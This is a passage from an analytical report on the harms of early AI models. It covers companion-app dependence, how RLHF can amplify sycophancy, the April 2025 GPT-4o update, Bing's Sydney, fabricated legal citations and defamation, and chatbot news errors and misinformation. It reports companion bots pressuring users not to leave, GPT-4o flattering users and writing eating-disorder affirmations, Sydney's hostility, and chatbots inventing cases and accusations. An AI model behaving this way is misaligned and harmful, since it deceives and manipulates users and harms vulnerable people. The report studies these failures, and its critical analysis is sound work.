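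Replika's fix addressed a real danger to children but hurt adults who had grown attached to the product. A developer can retrain a model in days, but by then some users may have built part of their lives around the old one. Correcting a fault late can therefore cause harm that an earlier correction would have avoided.

De Freitas and colleagues also surveyed 101 Replika users, who felt closer to their Replika than to a close friend and ranked only a close family member higher. Another 120 users rated out of 100 how much they would mourn losing different things. Replika scored 64, compared with 75 for a pet and 47 for a favourite brand. These users expected to be about as disappointed by losing a favourite app as by losing Replika, but to mourn the app less, so their answers seem to reflect more than annoyance at losing a good product.

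The researchers recruited these people through Replika's online communities, where devoted users gather, so the sample can't represent everyone who downloaded the app. The Reddit posts have the same limitation.

ChatGPT users answered the same kind of question about closeness very differently. *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (De Freitas, 2026) reports that they consistently ranked ChatGPT below every human relationship. This is the most direct comparison available, and it strongly suggests that attachment is less common among users of a general-purpose assistant.

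### Character.AI users and teenagers

In *Living with AI Companions*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) followed Character.AI users for about a year, longer than most studies have. They surveyed 1,182 people and later reached 439 of them again. Of those, 108 had stopped using the app. Among the 331 who still used it, 42% described their chatbot as a supportive companion and 41% as a tool or assistant. Companion apps, like ChatGPT, therefore have both practical and lonely users.

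People who used Character.AI intensively at the start tended to still be using it intensively a year later, and to use it more for companionship and tell it more about themselves. Sustained use was associated with lower well-being, mainly because heavier users spent less time with other people in person, but the estimated effect through reduced in-person contact was only about 0.02 standard deviations. The researchers measured in-person contact and well-being at the same time, so unhappiness might have led people to withdraw from others and use the app more.

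In a survey of 344 Character.AI users, Bhat's *Toward an Ethic of Synthetic Relationality* identified both addictive use and a feeling among users that their relationship with the chatbot was growing. De Freitas also describes an audit of five companion platforms, all of which used emotional pressure when users tried to say goodbye, with lines such as "I exist solely for you, remember?"

In a 2025 survey of 1,060 teenagers aged 13 to 17 by Common Sense Media, an American organisation, 72% had tried an AI companion and 13% used one daily, according to De Freitas. A third had chosen one over a person to discuss something important, and 31% found such conversations at least as satisfying as talking to friends. These figures show that the habit is common, but not how many teenagers would struggle to give it up or how many would see their friends less because of it.

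### Relief from loneliness

Companion apps can also make people feel better. In randomized experiments that De Freitas and colleagues published in 2024, people felt less lonely after talking to an AI companion. Talking to the companion helped about as much as talking to a human stranger, and more than watching YouTube or using a task-based AI assistant. People seemed to benefit mainly because they felt heard. The benefit returned each day over a week of use but did not build up.

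Results from other experiments are mixed. In a six-week study, college students given a wellness companion reported better well-being and a stronger connection to their university than students without one. In another experiment, daily texting with a randomly chosen human peer reduced loneliness more than texting with a chatbot. But the human pairs had first met briefly in person, which may have given them an advantage.

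These benefits matter for judging dependence. Someone who talks to Replika every night might otherwise have called a friend, or might have had nobody to call. The 30 students who credited Replika with preventing a suicide attempt could reasonably say they depended on it and were better off. A high score on a dependence questionnaire can't distinguish between these situations.

### When OpenAI withdrew GPT-4o

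OpenAI replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5 on 7 August 2025. Users protested under the hashtag #keep4o, and within days the company brought the old model back. *Empathy Is Not What Changed* (2026) reports that users called GPT-4o a companion and a substitute for a therapist, and described its successors as "cold" and "soulless". One student told Altman that GPT-5 was wearing "the skin of my dead friend" (quoted in Lai, *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human*, 2026).

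OpenAI retired GPT-4o from ChatGPT on 13 February 2026, this time with two weeks' notice. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) reports in *Panicked about losing GPT-4o, some ChatGPT users are building DIY versions* that some users tried to build their own versions before it disappeared.

The protests are strong evidence that some people had become attached to a general-purpose assistant. Lai read 1,482 English-language posts from the first nine days. About 27% expressed attachment to GPT-4o as a companion, and 13% described relying on it for work or other practical tasks. Some users had spent months learning to get good results from it and building it into their jobs, so they had a practical reason to object.

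*The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles* (Wu, 2026) used a language model to sort 61,846 posts in 38 languages, from August 2025 to March 2026, by the reasons they gave for keeping GPT-4o. Of the 22,879 posts with a clear reason (some gave two), 37% mentioned trust, emotional support or the continuity of a relationship, 31% the style or quality of GPT-4o's answers, 29% users' rights and 28% the lack of an equivalent replacement. Many protesters were therefore also making an ordinary consumer complaint.

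The protests can't show how many people were dependent. Lai's posts came from 381 accounts and Wu's from 6,270, and even the larger number is roughly one account for every 128,000 of ChatGPT's 800 million weekly users. This ratio can't be used to estimate how rare attachment was, because most people who miss a chatbot do not campaign about it on X. A post also can't show whether its writer had withdrawn from other people or how they felt a month later, and people writing for an audience may exaggerate.

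When OpenAI (2026) announced GPT-4o's retirement, it said that only 0.1% of users still chose the model each day. That figure leaves out many attached users who could no longer easily choose it, because OpenAI had restored it only for paying customers. Some of those who did choose it probably just liked how it wrote.

OpenAI could see from its own data that some conversations were emotional, and its survey had found distress about changes. Wu notes that OpenAI had presented lower "unhealthy levels of emotional reliance" as one of GPT-5's improvements over GPT-4o. OpenAI therefore knew about the problem, but it seems to have underestimated how people would react to losing the model they relied on, and it had to reverse its first withdrawal of GPT-4o. The withdrawal made people's attachment much more visible than ordinary use had.

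### Two weeks without AI

The best evidence on how general-purpose assistants affect people's social lives comes from *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2026), a randomized experiment with 625 Americans who used ChatGPT for at least 15 minutes a day. The researchers asked 306 of them, chosen at random, to give up AI assistants for two weeks and the other 319 to do so for one day. A browser extension blocked 36 AI services and detected messages sent to ChatGPT from any device.

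Most participants used ChatGPT for practical purposes, and only 3.2% of their conversations concerned relationships or personal reflection. Even so, those who gave it up for two weeks became less lonely than those who didn't, by 0.10 standard deviations. If loneliness scores follow a bell curve, that would move a typical person from the 50th percentile of loneliness to about the 46th. They also saw people in person more often and felt better supported. Their general well-being and time spent working did not change significantly.

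Some people said they had asked a relative for a recipe or discussed ideas with a colleague instead of using ChatGPT. Small exchanges like these may help people stay connected. Loneliness fell more among people who had used ChatGPT for longer, but the reduction did not depend on how many minutes a day they spent on it, which is another reason not to treat heavy use as the only danger.

The experiment has some weaknesses. Everyone knew which group they were in, and people who gave up AI might have expected to feel more sociable. More people dropped out of the one-day group (26%) than the two-week group (14%), although the result held up when the researchers adjusted for this. The difference in loneliness was still there two weeks after the experiment, but only about 70% of participants answered the follow-up survey.

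The experiment by Zhao and colleagues also provides some evidence against widespread dependence. Of the 263 people in the two-week group who completed the final survey, 214 went the full two weeks without AI, though they were paid $80 to do so. But the experiment admitted only people willing to give up AI for $40 a week, so it measured the effect of ordinary use and probably missed the most dependent users.

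Its results are compatible with the experiments in which companion apps relieved loneliness. A chatbot can make someone less lonely for an evening and still, if they turn to it first for months, leave them with fewer reasons to talk to other people.

### Rates and headcounts

Nobody has given the same dependence questionnaire to representative samples of ChatGPT and companion-app users, but the evidence on closeness and mourning makes it likely that the rate of dependence is much higher on companion apps. Comparing the number of people affected also requires knowing how many people use each.

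In October 2025, OpenAI estimated that 0.15% of weekly users showed possible heightened attachment, which comes to 1.2 million people. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) cites this estimate as a sign of risk. The table shows what share of each companion app's users would have to be attached to match 1.2 million. The figures for the apps come from De Freitas.

| Product | Users | Share that equals 1.2 million people |
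|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 800 million a week | 0.15% |
| Character.AI | 28 million active | 4.3% |
| Chai | 4 million active | 30% |
| Replika | 2.5 million active | 48% |

If 20% of Replika's users were dependent on it (an invented figure), the rate would be 133 times ChatGPT's. But that would be only 500,000 people, less than half of ChatGPT's total, because ChatGPT has far more users.

The result depends on the app, though. If 20% of Character.AI's users were dependent, that would be 5.6 million people, more than four times as many as on ChatGPT. Together, the three companion apps would pass ChatGPT's total if 3.5% of their users were attached. So it is unclear which kind of product has more dependent users, and the answer could change with a different definition of dependence. Roughly half of Replika's users have a romantic relationship with their companion, according to De Freitas and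 colleagues, but some of them may be able to stop whenever they like. OpenAI instead counted signs of attachment in conversations during a single week.

The ChatGPT headcount also leaves out the effect that Zhao and colleagues found. If ordinary use makes people slightly lonelier, the total harm could exceed the harm to the 1.2 million, and no detector of emotional language would flag it.

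## Did the harms come from RLHF or from the products built around it?

RLHF probably made chat assistants more likely to agree with their users, and in April 2025 a change to ChatGPT's training made the problem much worse for several days. But models can develop this tendency before RLHF begins, and product features such as memory strengthen it. Many of the other dangerous replies came from a different problem, the assistant's failure to refuse a request.

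The cause of the harms matters to the learn-while-weak argument. A company can switch off a product feature in a day, but a fault in the training method may return in every model trained the same way, including much stronger ones. A training fault is therefore more dangerous and more worth discovering early.

### From approval to agreement

Sycophancy is a model's tendency to agree with or flatter users at the expense of truth or the users' own interests. Training on human approval can produce it even if raters only slightly prefer answers that agree with them.

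The reward model learns from pairs of answers. It gives answer A the score r_A and answer B the score r_B, and the usual formula for predicting which one a rater will choose is:

P(A preferred to B) = σ(r_A − r_B), where σ(t) = 1 / (1 + e^(−t))

Equal scores give a prediction of 50%, and a wider gap gives a more confident one. Training adjusts the scores until the predictions match the raters' choices. If raters prefer an agreeable answer to a correct one 60% of the time, the odds are 60 to 40, or 1.5, and the gap between the scores is the natural logarithm of 1.5, about 0.41.

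Next, the developer trains the language model to earn high scores, with a penalty for moving too far from the model it started as. Without the penalty, the model might drift into strange text that happens to score well. The ideal solution gives each answer a probability π that follows this rule:

π ∝ π_ref · exp(r/β)

The symbol ∝ means "is proportional to", π_ref is the probability of that answer before this stage of training, r is its score, and β is the strength of the penalty. When β is small, the score has more influence than π_ref. Dividing the gap of 0.41 by a β of 0.1 gives about 4.1, which raises the odds of the agreeable answer about 58-fold. A model that gave that answer half the time before this stage would give it 98% of the time afterward, although four in ten of the raters' choices had gone against it.

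This calculation assumes only two possible answers, unlimited ratings, perfect training and no other goals. The result also depends heavily on β. If β were 1, the odds would rise only 1.5-fold.

The starting model also matters, according to *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, 2026), which analyses the same formula. If a model already gives the true answer almost every time, there is little agreement to amplify. A 58-fold rise in the odds would take agreeable answers from one reply in 1,000 to about one in 18.

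Shapira and colleagues also proved that a majority preference for agreement does not always make a model more agreeable. In an invented example, a model has ten equally likely ways to agree with a user's mistake. Nine of them beat the correction 60% of the time, but the tenth wins only 1% of the time. The average score for agreeing is then slightly lower than the score for correcting, so very gentle training reduces agreement. Stronger training eliminates the tenth answer and promotes the other nine, so agreement increases.

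Shapira and colleagues tested publicly available reward models on factual questions to which they had added a user's mistaken belief. For each question, they generated 64 answers that agreed with the belief and 64 that corrected it. The agreeing answers received a higher average score on roughly 30% to 40% of the questions. When the researchers picked the highest-scoring answer from a growing number of attempts, sycophancy rose on those questions and fell on the rest. Optimising for approval can therefore make a model more truthful on some questions and less truthful on others.

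### How much do raters reward agreement?

The best-known early evidence comes from *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (Sharma, Tong et al., 2023), which tested Claude 1.3, Claude 2, GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Llama 2, all trained with human feedback. When a user replied to an answer with "I don't think that's right. Are you sure?", Claude 1.3 wrongly admitted a mistake on 98% of questions. The assistants also praised an argument more if the user said they liked it.

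The team then looked for the cause in 15,000 of the human comparisons Anthropic had collected for training. Whether an answer matched the user's beliefs was one of the best predictors of whether a rater would choose it. But raters also rewarded truthfulness, and no single feature changed an answer's chance of being chosen by more than about 6%.

Claude 2's reward model was more susceptible to sycophancy. It scored a persuasive sycophantic answer above a bare correction 95% of the time. Corrections that explained the mistake usually scored higher than the sycophantic answer, but on the hardest misconceptions they scored lower 45% of the time. Each sycophantic answer had been selected from 4,096 attempts, so it was much more persuasive than an ordinary one.

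Sharma and colleagues found that some kinds of sycophancy increased during Claude 2's reinforcement learning, but the model was already sycophantic when that stage began. In another experiment, selecting answers with the reward model used in that training reduced two kinds of sycophancy. These results don't show that RLHF was the only cause of sycophancy.

A larger analysis from Meta suggests that it matters a great deal who the raters are. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues, 2026) measured how agreeable the chosen and rejected answers were in three collections of human comparisons. The table's figures for raters' choices exclude pairs in which both answers were equally agreeable. The last column applies the formula above to those choices, as an illustration.

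| Dataset | Who chose | Pairs with equally agreeable answers | More agreeable answer chosen, in the other pairs | Rise in its odds if β = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's HH-RLHF | Paid crowdworkers | 40% | 59% | 35-fold |
| Chatbot Arena | Users of a public website | 52% | 59% | 37-fold |
| Community Alignment | People recruited in five countries | 70% | 52% | 2.7-fold |

The invented figure of 60% is therefore realistic for two of the datasets. But much of this agreement was deserved, because the user was right. Cases where the user made a false moral or interpersonal claim are more worrying. In Chatbot Arena, the chosen answer was the more agreeable one 23 percentage points more often than the rejected answer was. In Community Alignment, raters slightly preferred the less agreeable answer.

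*Via Negativa for AI Alignment* (2026) takes a bleaker view. It argues that sycophancy is built into training on preferences, because a choice between two answers cannot record why the rater chose one, and that no amount of preference data can remove it. The differences between Meta's three datasets are a good reason to doubt the strongest version of this claim. Different raters and instructions might reduce sycophancy even if more data of the same kind does not. But Bhattacharjee and colleagues did not train models on the three datasets, so they could not confirm that the third would produce a less sycophantic assistant.

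Replacing human raters with an AI judge does not necessarily solve the problem. Meta's team asked Claude to write scoring rules for 20 values. The rules for "supportiveness" rewarded answers that validated the user's views, and those for "social harmony" rewarded avoiding contentious corrections even when the user was factually wrong. The researchers trained a small Llama model under each set of rules and under an opposite set. The trained models agreed inappropriately 39.9% of the time when the rules emphasised a value and 36.9% when they suppressed it. The researchers had deliberately chosen values likely to cause trouble, and randomly chosen ones had mixed effects.

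Sycophancy also affects users. Cheng and colleagues reported in *Science* in 2026 that sycophantic AI made people less inclined to act for others' benefit and promoted dependence on the AI. Ibrahim and colleagues reported in *Nature* the same year that training models to be warm can make them less accurate and more sycophantic. A developer who wants a friendly product may therefore make it sycophantic without intending to reward flattery. Bhattacharjee and colleagues cite both results.

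### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

ChatGPT's best-known case of sycophancy began on 24 April 2025, when OpenAI started to release an update to GPT-4o. The update combined several changes, including an attempt to make better use of feedback, improvements to memory and more recent data. Each had looked beneficial on its own.

During reinforcement learning, OpenAI scores its models' answers on several things at once, such as correctness, helpfulness, safety and whether users like them. The update added a reward signal from the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explained that the update's changes had together weakened the main reward signal, "which had been holding sycophancy in check". OpenAI thought the users' ratings had probably added to the sycophancy, because users sometimes favour more agreeable replies.

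So one reward signal encouraged flattery while another had been restraining it. This is good evidence that training on approval can cause harm and that developers can limit the harm by rewarding other things. OpenAI called its explanation an early assessment and did not say how much weight it had given each signal, so outsiders cannot calculate how much the thumbs data contributed.

OpenAI tested the update before releasing it. The automated tests generally looked good, and the small number of users who tried it seemed to like it. Some expert testers felt the model's behaviour was slightly off, but they were mainly concerned about its tone and style, and nobody explicitly flagged sycophancy. OpenAI staff had been discussing the risk of sycophancy in GPT-4o for a while, and Sharma and colleagues had published a set of tests for it 18 months before the release, but the release process included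 no test for sycophancy.

OpenAI weighed good test results against its testers' vague unease and went ahead, which it later described as "the wrong call". The user trial was a poor safeguard because it measured much the same thing as the new reward signal. If a model learns to please people in the moment, a test of whether they are pleased will make the fault look like an improvement.

OpenAI finished releasing the updated model on Friday 25 April. It wrote that the model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them towards impulsive actions. *The User Is Always… a Genius!* cites an example from Bloomberg in which a user pretending to have an eating disorder asked ChatGPT for affirmations that celebrated hunger pangs and dizziness, and ChatGPT wrote them.

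By Sunday OpenAI could see that something was wrong. Late that night it changed the instructions ChatGPT receives before every conversation, expecting this to reduce much of the damage quickly. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

In its first explanation, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, published on 29 April, OpenAI blamed too much focus on short-term feedback and too little attention to how people's use of ChatGPT changes over time. The programmer Simon Willison called that post "relatively thin" but welcomed the fuller account of 2 May, comparing it to a good engineering report on a service failure (Willison (2025), in *2nd May 2025*).

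In the second account, OpenAI said it had learned how many people used ChatGPT for deeply personal advice, which it had not seen as much even a year earlier. OpenAI did learn this from public use, but only two and a half years after launch. Withdrawing the update also did not address whatever part other versions of GPT-4o played in the deaths and delusions that led to the lawsuits.

### Bing's "Sydney"

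Microsoft's Bing chatbot failed in almost the opposite way. After Microsoft opened it to a limited group of users in February 2023, some found that it could become hostile, possessive or paranoid. It often called itself Sydney, its name during development. It told a Verge reporter that it had spied on its developers through their webcams, and insisted to a New York Times reporter that he did not love his wife (*Bing Unbound*). The alignment researcher Evan Hubinger collected other examples in *Bing chat is blatantly aggressively misaligned*, including one where it told a user, "I don't think you matter to me."

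ChatGPT had not behaved like this, and people disagreed about why Sydney did. The writer Gwern argued in the comments on Hubinger's post that Sydney was a version of GPT-4 that Microsoft had trained on sample conversations but not with RLHF. He considered this confirmed after The Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had warned Microsoft about releasing the model without more training. But the warning does not show which kind of training was missing.

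Gary Marcus, a psychologist and critic of the AI industry, suggested in Communications of the ACM that Microsoft might have applied its existing RLHF to a newer model and found that it did not work. The New Yorker later reported that hundreds of workers had compared pairs of answers from Microsoft's version of GPT-4. This work was RLHF, but it may have been done after Sydney's release.

Microsoft's *The new Bing* (2023) confirms that the chatbot used GPT-4 and describes expert testing, content filters and written instructions to the model, but these details do not settle the dispute. If Gwern was right, Sydney's behavior is evidence of what RLHF can prevent. If Marcus was right, a method that worked on one model failed on a stronger one, and the learn-while-weak argument depends on that not happening.

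In *The new Bing & Edge*, a post about the first week of testing, Microsoft attributed the problem to long conversations. It said that chats of 15 or more questions could confuse the model, and that the model sometimes copied the user's tone. Copying tone plausibly explains some of the hostility, since many users were trying to provoke the model. It also means that a model can mirror a user's mood without flattering them.

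The same post reported that 71% of users' ratings of Bing's AI answers were positive. That overall figure did not reveal the rare conversations that went badly wrong, just as users' approval did not reveal the problem with GPT-4o two years later.

Microsoft first tried to fix the problem by changing the product, limiting users to five exchanges per conversation and 50 per day (*The new Bing & Edge*). It later wrote that it was testing in public because its own testing would not typically find long conversations (*The new Bing and Edge increasing limits on chat sessions*). Mikhail Parakhin, who worked on Bing, said earlier versions had run in several countries for a year without a complaint of this type. But commenters on Hubinger's post found what appeared to be a conversation from November 2022 in which a user told Sydney that they wanted to report its misbehaviour. If it is genuine, a user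 encountered the fault three months before the launch and Microsoft missed it.

RLHF by a large developer also cannot explain the case of Eliza, the Belgian man's chatbot. Its underlying model, GPT-J, was trained to predict text, without the use of human ratings. Such a model tends to continue a conversation in the tone it began in, so one frightened message about the climate can easily lead to another. However, Eliza's behaviour may also have come from Chai's changes to the model. Better safety training might have made the chatbot challenge him or direct him to help sooner.

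### Memory, long conversations, voice and engagement

Companies add features to a trained model before it reaches the public, and some of these features increase sycophancy. Bhattacharjee and colleagues gave 14 models questions designed to invite unwarranted agreement. Adding a one-paragraph profile of the user just before the question raised the rate of inappropriate agreement by an average of 7 percentage points, while adding somebody else's profile made little difference. The user's profile raised the rate for every model, by as little as 0.3 points for Claude 4.6 Opus and as much as 21.4 for GPT-4o Mini.

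This experiment isolates the effect of the profile, because each model's training was the same with and without it. But the users were invented and their profiles were accurate and relevant, while a real product's memory may be patchy. OpenAI has said that memory made sycophancy worse in some cases, but that it had no evidence of a broad effect.

The content of a long conversation seems to matter more than its length. When Bhattacharjee and colleagues placed a long conversation with a particular user before the question, inappropriate agreement rose by about 2 points. An equally long series of maths, science and coding questions lowered it by 1.5 points. The conversations were prewritten, so the experiment could not test how a model and a real person influence each other over several weeks. In August 2025 OpenAI acknowledged that its safeguards could become less reliable in long conversations,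 which is when people with delusions or suicidal thoughts may need them most.

The models also gave in more often to people who seemed unwilling to hear disagreement. When given no profile or earlier conversation, they agreed inappropriately in 34% of their answers to such users and 14% of their answers to users who seemed open to correction. People with delusions most need a chatbot to challenge them, but they are likely to be challenged the least because they are very hard to persuade.

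A human-like voice is a less likely cause of the harms, since voice users in OpenAI's four-week trial with MIT were slightly less emotionally dependent than people who typed.

A company can pursue engagement through both training and product design. If it rewards a model for longer conversations, human behaviour becomes the training signal, and the model may learn to flatter people to keep them talking. The company can also leave the model unchanged and add reminders, suggested replies or a character who begs the user not to leave, as some companion apps did. When OpenAI tested updates on small groups of users, it looked at patterns of use as well as ratings. A model that made people dependent could have looked successful in such a test, though this does not show that OpenAI trained GPT-4o to maximise time spent. After the April update, OpenAI said it would give much more weight to users'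 long-term satisfaction.

### Which harms belong to RLHF?

The harms fall into three groups: those RLHF helped cause, those it failed to prevent, and those it enabled by making assistants useful enough for millions of people to adopt. Several harms belong in more than one group.

| Harm | Most likely role of RLHF | Other causes |
|---|---|---|
| Flattery after the April 2025 update | Helped to cause it | Memory; no sycophancy test before launch |
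| Agreement with users' delusions | Probably made it worse | Earlier training; memory; long conversations |
| Dangerous advice on drugs, diets and self-harm | Failed to prevent it | Weak age checks; missing context |
| Sydney's hostility | Absent, or failed to prevent it | Long conversations; provocation by users |
| Emotional dependence on general-purpose assistants | Made it possible, and may have added to it | Memory; constant availability; users' loneliness |
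| Less everyday contact with other people | Made it possible | Convenience; free access |

Dangerous advice is harder to classify than it looks in the table. RLHF taught ChatGPT to refuse many harmful requests, while GPT-3 would have refused very few. But GPT-3 might have responded to a request for an extreme diet plan with a rambling web page, whereas ChatGPT could produce a clear, personalised plan. RLHF made the model more useful to most people, so when it failed to refuse, its answers were also more useful to someone who wanted to hurt themselves.

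Agreement with delusions is the most important uncertain case. In the simulated conversations, several companies' models often confirmed a user's false beliefs, and the mathematics gives a plausible reason. But nobody has run the decisive comparison, which would test one model on the same delusional conversations before and after RLHF, with the same instructions and no memory. Developers have the models to do this. There is good evidence that RLHF contributed, but how much it contributed is unknown without that comparison.

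RLHF can make each conversation safer and still increase the total harm by making the assistant more popular. If it halved the rate of harmful replies but made the assistant so useful that people had ten times as many conversations, there would be five times as many harmful replies, along with ten times as many chances to help someone. If Christiano was right that RLHF was not the main reason for ChatGPT's impact, most of the harms of popularity came from OpenAI's decision to offer a free chatbot to everyone, and an assistant trained only to imitate good answers might have caused many of them too.

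## How much did early assistants mislead the public?

Early assistants gave people a lot of false information, including invented court cases, false accusations and garbled news. There is much less evidence that they changed what large numbers of people believed, and researchers found no sign that they swung the 2024 elections.

Those two findings are compatible because they concern different things. An assistant can give a false answer to someone who wanted the truth, and people can deliberately use it to write falsehoods for others to read. Neither necessarily changes anyone's mind, and an assistant can also change minds with accurate claims.

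### Invented court cases

In 2023, lawyers for a man suing the airline Avianca over an injury used ChatGPT for legal research. They filed a document citing at least six court decisions that did not exist, with made-up quotations, according to *AI Hallucination Cases*, an online database kept by the legal researcher Damien Charlotin. When Avianca's lawyers and the court questioned the cases, the man's lawyers stood by them and submitted what they said were copies of the decisions, which ChatGPT had also written.

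The judge, Kevin Castel, fined the two lawyers and their firm $5,000. He also made them write to their client and to every judge ChatGPT had falsely named as the author of a decision. Castel's *Opinion and Order on Sanctions* (2023) found "nothing inherently improper" in using a reliable AI tool, but held that lawyers must check what they file.

*Mata v. Avianca* made news around the world, so lawyers should have known about the fault from June 2023, but the number of cases kept growing. By the end of 2025 Charlotin had found 712 decisions about invented material, about 90% of them from that year, according to Bloomberg Government's *AI-Faked Cases Become Core Issue Irritating Overworked Judges* (2025). His database listed 1,455 cases on 17 May 2026 and, according to the legal technology company Vaquill, 2,184 on 10 October. It grew by roughly five cases a day in 2026, both before and after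 17 May, so the steep growth of 2025 may have levelled off.

Nobody knows how many court filings AI helped to write, so the count can't be converted into a rate. More lawyers now use AI, and more opponents know to look for fake citations. Better tools have not removed the problem. UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026) cites research in which specialised legal tools, which look up real documents before they answer, still made things up at rates of 17% to 33%.

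Courts are also unusually good at catching this kind of error, since the other side has the skill and a strong motive to check every citation. Someone who asks ChatGPT about their rights as a tenant has no opponent to check the answer.

### False accusations

ChatGPT also falsely described real people as criminals. In 2023 it wrote that Brian Hood, an Australian mayor, had gone to prison over a bribery scandal in which he had actually been the whistleblower. It also wrote that Jonathan Turley, an American law professor, had sexually harassed a student, and cited a Washington Post article that did not exist. In 2025 a Norwegian man, Arve Hjalmar Holmen, complained to his country's data protection authority that ChatGPT had written that he murdered two of his sons.

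The first American defamation suit against OpenAI failed. Mark Walters, a radio host in Georgia, sued after a journalist received a ChatGPT response stating that Walters had been accused of embezzling money from a gun-rights group. The journalist soon found that the claim was false and never published it. A Georgia judge ruled for OpenAI in May 2025, partly because the journalist had not believed the claim, OpenAI warned users about errors, and Walters could not show that he had lost anything.

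That reasoning suits a case where one sceptical professional saw the answer. But an employer who looks up a job applicant might believe a similar answer and reject the applicant without saying why. Neither the applicant nor OpenAI would then have any way of finding out about it.

By late 2024, users had noticed that ChatGPT broke off with an error message when it was about to write Hood's or Turley's name. Blocking a name stops the false story quickly, but it also stops true answers about that person and anyone who shares the name, and it doesn't prevent false stories about other people.

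### Answers about the news

The BBC and the European Broadcasting Union (EBU), an association of public broadcasters, ran the largest test of news answers. For the EBU's *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025), 22 broadcasters in 18 countries asked the free versions of ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity the same 30 questions in May and June 2025. The questions came from real audiences, and each included an instruction to use the broadcaster's own reporting where possible. Journalists judged 2,709 answers in 14 languages.

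They found at least one significant problem in 45% of the answers, and some problem, however small, in 81%.

| Assistant | Answers with any significant problem | Answers with a significant sourcing problem |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini | 76% | 72% |
| Copilot | 37% | 15% |
| ChatGPT | 36% | 24% |
| Perplexity | 30% | 15% |
| All four | 45% | 31% |

The 45% includes answers with problems other than inaccuracy. The most common problem was poor sourcing, such as citing a page that did not support the answer or giving no source at all. Significant problems with accuracy affected 20% of answers.

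Some answers contained both factual and sourcing errors. When asked in French whether Elon Musk had given a Nazi salute, Gemini relied on a Radio France comedy segment, presented its jokes as fact and linked to a video from a different news organisation.

The assistants did best on simple, stable facts. Leaving sourcing aside, 9% of answers about how many countries would host the 2026 World Cup had a significant problem, compared with 47% of answers about the death toll of the Myanmar earthquake. People are most likely to need help with questions like the second, whose answers are still changing.

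The study has some limits. The judges worked for broadcasters, which compete with AI companies for readers and object to how those companies use their work. Asking the assistants for one broadcaster's reporting may also have made it harder for them to give good sources. The study had no comparison group, so it can't show whether people would have got better answers from a search engine or a newspaper.

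The assistants had also improved somewhat since a similar BBC test a few months earlier. In the BBC's part of the study, the share of answers with significant problems fell from 51% to 37%. Over the same period, the share of questions the assistants refused fell from 3% to 0.5%. An assistant that always answers is more useful, but refusing is the safest response to a question it can't handle.

BBC research found that just over a third of British adults, and almost half of those under 35, completely trusted AI to summarise information accurately. Readers could correct many of the errors by opening the sources, but in *Unreliable AI answers are 'good enough' for most users of platforms*, Reeves (2026) reports that only one in four ChatGPT users say they click on the links.

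### NewsGuard's changing audits

In June 2024 NewsGuard, a company that tracks false claims and rates news websites, found that ten leading chatbots repeated Russian disinformation in about a third of their answers. It tested them on 19 false stories from a network of websites posing as local American newspapers. The Independent's *Top AI chatbots are beginning to spew Russian propaganda, report warns* says the company asked about each story with a neutral question, a question that assumed the story was true, and an open request for help in spreading it.

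Mixing these questions makes the headline figure hard to interpret. A chatbot misleads its user when it answers a neutral question with Russian propaganda, but when it writes propaganda on request, it helps the user mislead others. A rate of one-third could mean that chatbots misled a third of honest users, or that they misled none and wrote propaganda for everyone who asked for it.

NewsGuard's earliest tests almost entirely measured whether a chatbot would write falsehoods when asked. In January 2023, NewsGuard asked ChatGPT to write articles and posts promoting 100 known falsehoods, and ChatGPT did so for 80 of them. When NewsGuard repeated the test with GPT-4 that March, the newer model did so for all 100. Those results showed how little effort it took to write propaganda with an assistant, but they can't be combined with the later audits into a single trend.

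From mid-2024 NewsGuard ran its tests monthly, using false claims then in the news. Its best-known finding is in *AI False Information Rate Nearly Doubles in One Year* (2025). The table also includes July 2025, from NewsGuard's *July 2025 — AI False Claim Monitor* (2025). For August 2024 and August 2025, the last column is what remains after subtracting the other two columns.

| Month | Repeated the false claim | Gave no answer | Corrected the claim |
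|---|---|---|---|
| August 2024 | 18% | 31% | 51% |
| July 2025 | 20% | 5% | 75% |
| August 2025 | 35% | 0% | 65% |

The rate of false answers nearly doubled between the two Augusts, but the rate of correct answers also rose, from 51% to 65%, because the chatbots had stopped declining to answer. Among the questions they answered, the share of false answers rose much less, from 26% to 35%.

The July 2025 audit result is another reason for caution. The chatbots repeated false claims 20% of the time in July and 35% in August, so comparing July 2025 with August 2024 would have shown hardly any change. Each audit uses a small set of new claims, and some sets are harder than others.

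NewsGuard's explanation for the rise is still plausible. Chatbots had gained the ability to search the web, where propagandists had planted false articles for them to find. Companies added search partly to keep answers up to date, but it probably also made chatbots more likely to repeat false claims.

### The elections of 2024

In May 2023 Altman told the US Senate that one of his greatest concerns was the models' ability to manipulate and persuade people one to one, with an election due the following year. In January 2024 experts surveyed by the World Economic Forum ranked misinformation the most severe global risk of the next two years.

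Before the New Hampshire primary, voters received calls in which an AI imitation of Joe Biden's voice told them not to vote. But after the US presidential election, several analyses concluded that fears of a wave of AI misinformation had been largely overblown, according to Lawfare, a publication on law and security. Most falsehoods still came from crude video edits, memes and altered headlines.

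In *We Looked at 78 Election Deepfakes* (2024), Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan of Princeton University examined 78 known uses of AI in that year's elections around the world and found no intent to deceive in half of them. Some candidates, for example, had used AI to translate their speeches. Kapoor and Narayanan judged that the makers of the deceptive half could have produced something similar cheaply without AI. Meta reported that AI content made up less than 1% of the election, political and social misinformation that its fact-checkers rated during the year's major elections.

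These studies mostly counted images, video and audio, which people can recognise as fake and report. Text from ChatGPT is much harder to identify, so a propagandist who used it to polish a thousand comments would probably not appear in these counts. OpenAI can see some of this activity in its records. In October 2024 it said it had disrupted more than 20 deceptive operations that year and had not seen any of them build a viral audience through its models.

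None of the counts measured private conversations, which were what Altman had warned about. The best evidence on those comes from experiments.

### Can a conversation change someone's politics?

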